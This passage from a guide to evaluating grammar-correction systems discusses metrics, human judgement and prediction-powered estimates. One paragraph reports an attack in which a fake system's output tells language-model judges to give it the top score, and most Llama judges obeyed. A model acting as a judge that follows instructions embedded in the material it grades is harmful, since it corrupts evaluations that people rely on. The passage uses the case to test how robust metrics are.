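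Edit-based scores such as ERRANT's work best for comparing versions of a system that edit in a similar way. Suppose a developer updates a model and its recall on articles falls from 80% to 70% on the same test set. The references haven't changed, so they probably don't explain the drop, and the developer should look for a fault. The comparison is less reliable if the new version makes far more edits per sentence, because more of them are likely to be valid edits that the references lack. A quick way to check for this is to count each version's edits before comparing their F0.5 scores.

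Scores by error type also help an evaluator choose which corrections to read. For their fine-tuned GPT-4o, Labib and colleagues report a false insertion rate of 53% for missing adjectives and 52% for missing adverbs, compared with 7% for spelling. They suggest that the model learned to elaborate from its training text. The references can't show whether the extra words were padding or improvements, so an evaluator with limited time should read the adjective and adverb corrections first.

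Human judges should compare systems that edit in different styles, check whether corrections keep the meaning, and decide whether edits that differ from the reference are acceptable. They should rate meaning separately, because fluency seems to dominate their overall preferences.

### SEEDA's recommendations and later evidence

Kobayashi and colleagues, who collected the SEEDA judgements, advise researchers to report both an edit-based metric and one that scores whole sentences. They consider M2 on CoNLL-2014 inadequate by itself now that systems rewrite more fluently, and suggest adding SOME or IMPARA. Researchers could also write exhaustive fluent references or use a test set such as JFLEG. Kobayashi and colleagues add that language models may make useful judges, and that further human evaluation would be good if resources allow.

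Later results support using both kinds of metric. SOME and IMPARA still agree well with human rankings that include fluent rewrites, but ERRANT does not. Trained metrics also now take less compute to run, since the small reward model by Wu and colleagues agrees with SEEDA's judges about as often as GPT-5 does.

The attacks by Goto and colleagues weaken the case for relying on SOME, IMPARA or a language model. Besides the tests described earlier, they had six Llama models judge a fake system that returns an instruction to award the top score. Five of the six scored it above all ten real systems. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored it below all ten, but the later Llama 3.3 of the same size ranked it first, so a newer judge is not necessarily safer. A developer who has tuned a system to raise its SOME score should also evaluate it with something other than SOME.

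SEEDA's own data give little support to the advice about fluent references. Kobayashi and colleagues found that adding three fluent references per sentence helped only GLEU, while eleven minimal references helped both GLEU and M2. They suggest that three fluent references are too few and that edits are hard to extract from rewritten sentences. If a short sentence can have more than a thousand corrections, collecting them all is impractical anyway.

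They recommend testing metrics against both edit-based and sentence-based judgements, with and without the fluent versions, and repeating the test on groups of similar systems. Zhan and colleagues followed the first two recommendations for JELV. JELV's classifier helps more with individual sentences than with whole systems, which a single correlation would have hidden.

Human evaluation should not be optional, because SOME and IMPARA barely check meaning and so cannot replace a reader. A few hundred judgements can also be more useful than they seem if the evaluator uses the metric to make the results more precise.

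### Correcting an automatic average with a human sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set out a general method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Applied to corrections, it has four steps.

1. A program scores every output with a metric.
2. People rate a random sample of the outputs.
3. For each output in the sample, the evaluator subtracts the metric's score from the human rating.
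4. The evaluator adds the average difference to the metric's average for the outputs that nobody rated.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the same formula for estimating any average:

estimate = average metric score of the unrated outputs + average of (human rating − metric score) in the sample

Suppose a system has corrected the 1,312 sentences of CoNLL-2014 and people have rated 200 of the outputs on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average rating is 70. The metric averages 78 on the same 200 outputs and 80 on the other 1,112. Its average is 8 points above the human average in the sample, so the estimated human average for the other 1,112 is 80 − 8 = 72.

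A bias in the metric doesn't bias this estimate. If the metric gave every output 10 more points, its averages would be 88 and 90, the correction would be −18, and the estimate would still be 72. This also holds when the bias varies between outputs. A metric may underrate fluent rewrites and overrate cautious corrections, but a random sample has, on average, the same mix of the two as the remaining outputs, and therefore the same average error.

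The sum can also start from the human ratings: 70 + (80 − 78) = 72. The metric is then used only to estimate whether the sample was harder or easier than the rest. Here the sample looks 2 points harder, so the estimate is 2 points above the human average. If the metric's scores correlate only weakly with the human ratings, a 2-point gap between its averages doesn't imply a similar gap in the ratings, and the adjustment only adds noise.

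To allow for this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic put a weight λ on the adjustment in *PPI++* (2023):

estimate = human average + λ × (metric average of the unrated outputs − metric average in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the metric, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance, but some values make it vary less from one random sample to another. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive the best one. If *n* outputs have human ratings and *U* do not, it is:

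λ = ρ × (σ<sub>H</sub> / σ<sub>M</sub>) × U / (n + U)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between human ratings and metric scores across outputs, and σ<sub>H</sub> and σ<sub>M</sub> are their standard deviations. With this weight, the variance of the estimate equals the variance of the human average multiplied by:

1 − ρ² × U / (n + U)

In the example, U / (n + U) is 1112/1312, or 0.848. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1 − 0.25 × 0.848 = 0.788, so the 200 judgements are equivalent to 200 / 0.788, or about 254, judgements without a metric. The last column of the table assumes the human ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points.

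| Correlation ρ | What 200 judgements are worth | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | ±2.8 points |
| 0.3 | 217 | ±2.7 |
| 0.5 | 254 | ±2.5 |
| 0.8 | 437 | ±1.9 |
| 1 | 1,312 | ±1.1 |

The formula squares the correlation, so a mediocre metric saves very few human judgements. A negative correlation helps as much as a positive one of the same size, because λ becomes negative too. Using the original formula with a mediocre metric can make the estimate less precise. If ρ is 0.5 and both sets of scores have the same spread, setting λ to 1 makes the estimate from 200 judgements only as precise as one from about 170 judgements without the metric.

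The method requires a random sample, and nobody may tune the metric on the outputs that people rated. If the metric is a language model and an evaluator adjusts its prompt until its scores match the 200 ratings, it will look more accurate on those outputs than on the others, and the correction will be too small. Calculating λ from the same ratings can also make the margin of error look smaller than it is, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge but don't address. Taking λ from an earlier round of judgements avoids this problem.

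The metric must also give each output its own score. ERRANT's pooled F0.5 doesn't provide separate scores to average, but its F0.5 for single sentences would work. The metric and the judges can use different scales because λ converts one into the other.

### Comparing two systems

To compare systems A and B, people rate both systems' corrections of the same sources. The evaluator then replaces each human rating in the formula with A's rating minus B's, and each metric score with A's score minus B's.

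Suppose people rate A 4 points higher than B on 200 sources. The metric scores B higher, by 6 points on those sources and by 5 points on the other 1,112. With a λ of 0.4, the estimated difference is 4 + 0.4 × (−5 + 6), or 4.4 points in A's favour, even though the metric wrongly scores B higher on both sets of sources.

Using the same sources for both systems reduces the variance of the comparison, because a garbled source tends to lower both ratings and subtracting one from the other removes that effect. In the translation data that Gao and colleagues studied, giving each system different sources raised the variance of a comparison based only on human ratings by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

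However, metrics help less with differences between ratings than with single ratings. In the same data, the average correlation between metric and human scores was 0.27 to 0.43 for individual translations, but only 0.17 to 0.25 for differences between two translations of the same source. Metric scores often reflect how hard the source is, and subtracting one translation's score from the other's removes that information.

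### Ranking metrics by the judgements they save

These formulas suggest a different way to choose a metric. In August 2026, Gao and colleagues proposed ranking metrics by the share of human annotation they save. For every pair of systems, they square the correlation between the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores, then average the squares over all pairs. They applied this measure to six datasets from the WMT translation competitions, each with 11 to 17 systems and 25 to 35 metrics.

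| Translation | Best metric | Annotation it saves | Annotation BLEU saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

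In the example with 1,312 outputs, the best of these metrics would make 200 judgements worth between 217 and 237, and BLEU would make them worth 208 at most. When Gao and colleagues simulated annotating these datasets, the correlation between their measure and the number of judgements saved was between 0.86 and 0.99.

Ranking metrics by how much annotation they save gives a different order from ranking them by system-level correlation with human scores. For Japanese to English, the metric XLsim had the highest correlation of the 35 metrics, at 0.987, but came only nineteenth by annotation saved. It ranks whole systems well but is a weak guide to which of two translations of one sentence is better. Gao and colleagues tested only translation, so an evaluator of corrections should calculate the correlation from the judged sample instead of using a figure from this table.

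Savings of this size do not mean the estimator is poor. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used an earlier form of the method to evaluate summaries and answers to questions, and cut costs by only 7% to 13%. They proved that no other unbiased estimator would have cost less. They conclude that saving more requires better metrics or a better prompt for the human judges.

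The judges' prompt matters because inconsistent ratings are hard for any metric to predict. Suppose half the variance in single ratings comes from judges' inconsistency. Even a metric that perfectly predicted the average opinion of many judges would then correlate at only 0.71 with single ratings, and it could reduce the annotation needed by at most half.

Small samples need a different significance test. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with two equally good systems, the standard test should have wrongly declared one better 5% of the time. With only 20 judged sources, it did so up to 12.3% of the time, while a *permutation test* stayed close to 5%. The permutation test subtracts the metric's average difference, then randomly reverses the sign of each source's human and metric differences together and recalculates the estimate. After 1,000 repetitions, the evaluator counts how often these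 random reversals produced a difference as large as the real one. The test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

### Language models that agree with people as often as people do

A language model's ratings can serve as the metric in these formulas, but their usefulness depends on how closely they follow human judges' ratings. *METC*, published in November 2026, gives figures on this for a related task, in which human annotators, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all rated the same error labels. The annotators did not know which program had produced the labels.

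The language models agreed with people 62.3% to 70.9% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other (64% to 65%). On this evidence, replacing one of two annotators with a language model would hardly change how often the pair agreed.

But the two language models agreed with each other more often than either did with people, at 74.5% in English and 78.1% in German. They may share preferences that people don't have, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that their ratings are right. In English, people rated 71.1% of ERRANT's labels as good, compared with 67.4% for the study's own program, while both language models rated the study's program slightly higher. The differences are small and the margins of error overlap, so the true order is uncertain. Still, a judge can agree with people at a normal rate and favour one system. An evaluator with only the language models'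 ratings couldn't detect this bias, but a prediction-powered estimate corrects for it.

The developers recommend language models for broad comparisons and human annotation for close ones. This is sensible, but their annotators judged error labels, not whether the corrections were valid. Judging a correction also requires working out what the writer meant, which may be harder for a language model than for a person.

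### Choosing which outputs people judge

A simple random sample is the safest choice. The first 200 sentences of CoNLL-2014 would come from only about eight essays, so their writers and topics would have too much influence. Even in a random sample, sentences from the same essay may get similar ratings, but the formulas above treat every sentence as independent. Resampling whole essays instead of single sentences when calculating the margin of error accounts for this similarity.

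When comparing two systems, people don't need to judge cases where both gave the same output, because the difference is zero. This can save a lot of work. SEEDA contains 5,347 comparisons between distinct outputs, or 33,544 if identical outputs from different systems count separately. If two systems differ on 500 of 1,312 sources, people can judge a random 200 of those 500. A 5-point lead on that sample corresponds to a lead of 5 × 500/1312, or about 1.9 points, on the whole test set.

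An evaluator can also divide the outputs into groups, called *strata*, and sample some more heavily, as long as each group's result is weighted by the group's share of all outputs. A useful way to form the groups is by whether automatic judges agree. Labib and colleagues had people judge only the corrections on which two language models disagreed, so nobody checked for errors that the models shared. People could check for those errors by also judging a random sample of the corrections on which the models agreed.

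The models disagreed on about 617 of the 1,730 disputed corrections and agreed on the other 1,113. People found 82% of the first group at least as good as the reference, and the models rated 69% of the second group that highly. If people also judged 150 corrections from the second group and accepted only 60%, the weighted result would be 0.357 × 82% + 0.643 × 60%, or about 68%, instead of the published 73.76%. Pooling all 767 human verdicts without weights would give 78%, because the first group would be heavily overrepresented.

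The same caution applies to samples like SEEDA's, which favour sentences with diverse outputs. An evaluator who samples this way should record each output's chance of selection and weight its rating by the inverse of that chance.

### Blinding and the number of judges

Judges should see the versions in random order, without knowing which system wrote each one or how a metric scored it. They may still recognise a language model's polished prose. Clear instructions about the goal are the best way to keep judges from rewarding or punishing that style for its own sake.

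For a verdict on a particular edit, two or three judges are better than one, and they should discuss their disagreements. For estimating a system's average score with a fixed number of judgements, it is usually better to judge more outputs than to have more people judge each one. Suppose the evaluator can pay for 400 judgements, and real differences between outputs contribute as much to the variance as judges' inconsistency does. Having two people judge each of 200 outputs then gives a margin of error 22% wider than having one person judge each of 400.

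Some overlap between the judges' material is still necessary to measure how far they agree. SEEDA repeated at least 12.5% of its material for this purpose. Each judge should also see a similar mixture of systems. If a lenient judge rates most of system A's outputs and a strict one rates most of system B's, A will look better than it is, and collecting more judgements in the same way won't correct the error.

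### What to report

Other researchers should be able to repeat the evaluation and see where it could have gone wrong. A report should therefore give:

- the goal of correction and the judges' exact instructions
- how many outputs people judged, how the evaluator chose them, and any weights
- who the judges were, what context they saw, how often they agreed, and how many items they could not judge
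- the metric's version and references, or the language model's version and prompt
- the human average, the metric's average and the combined estimate with its margin of error, together with ρ and λ
- how often corrections changed the meaning, as a separate figure

The number of unjudged items matters because it can be large, as in the English part of *METC*, and those items are unlikely to be typical. If the garbled sentences go unjudged in a test of correction systems, the results apply only to the easier sentences.

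Reporting the human average separately lets readers see how much the metric changed the result. If the combined estimate lies far from the human average, the sample may not have been random, or someone may have scored the two sets of outputs with different versions of the metric.

### Cost and inconsistency

When the difference between systems is large, human evaluation takes less time than people often assume. Vadehra and colleagues found that professional editors took about 27 seconds to correct a system's output. At that rate, an editor would need an hour and a half for 200 outputs, whereas Bryant and Ng's annotators each took about 37 hours to write one set of references for CoNLL-2014. Unlike human judgements, though, those references can be reused to score new outputs.

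Detecting small differences between systems takes many more judgements. If the differences between two systems' ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, people must judge corrections of about 200 sources to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points. A difference of 2 points requires about 780 sources, and a difference of 1 point about 3,100, more than twice as many as CoNLL-2014 contains. Adding a metric whose score differences have a correlation of 0.5 with the differences in people's ratings reduces these numbers by at most a quarter. An evaluator who can't collect enough judgements should report that the systems are too close to separate. A higher automatic score alone would be weak evidence that readers prefer one of them.

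People are inconsistent judges, but random inconsistency widens the margin of error, so readers of the report can see its effect. A metric can give the same output the same score every time and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals for differences between translation systems using only GEMBA, a metric based on a large language model. The intervals were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference in human scores. When Gao and colleagues combined GEMBA with human judgements, close to 95% of the intervals did.

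Preferences that judges share are a more serious problem, because neither extra judgements nor a prediction-powered estimate removes their effect. The estimate corrects the metric towards the average human rating, so if judges overlook changes of meaning in fluent sentences, it won't account for those changes either. The evaluator has to address this when designing the task, by showing judges the surrounding text and asking whether a correction keeps the writer's meaning before asking how good it is.
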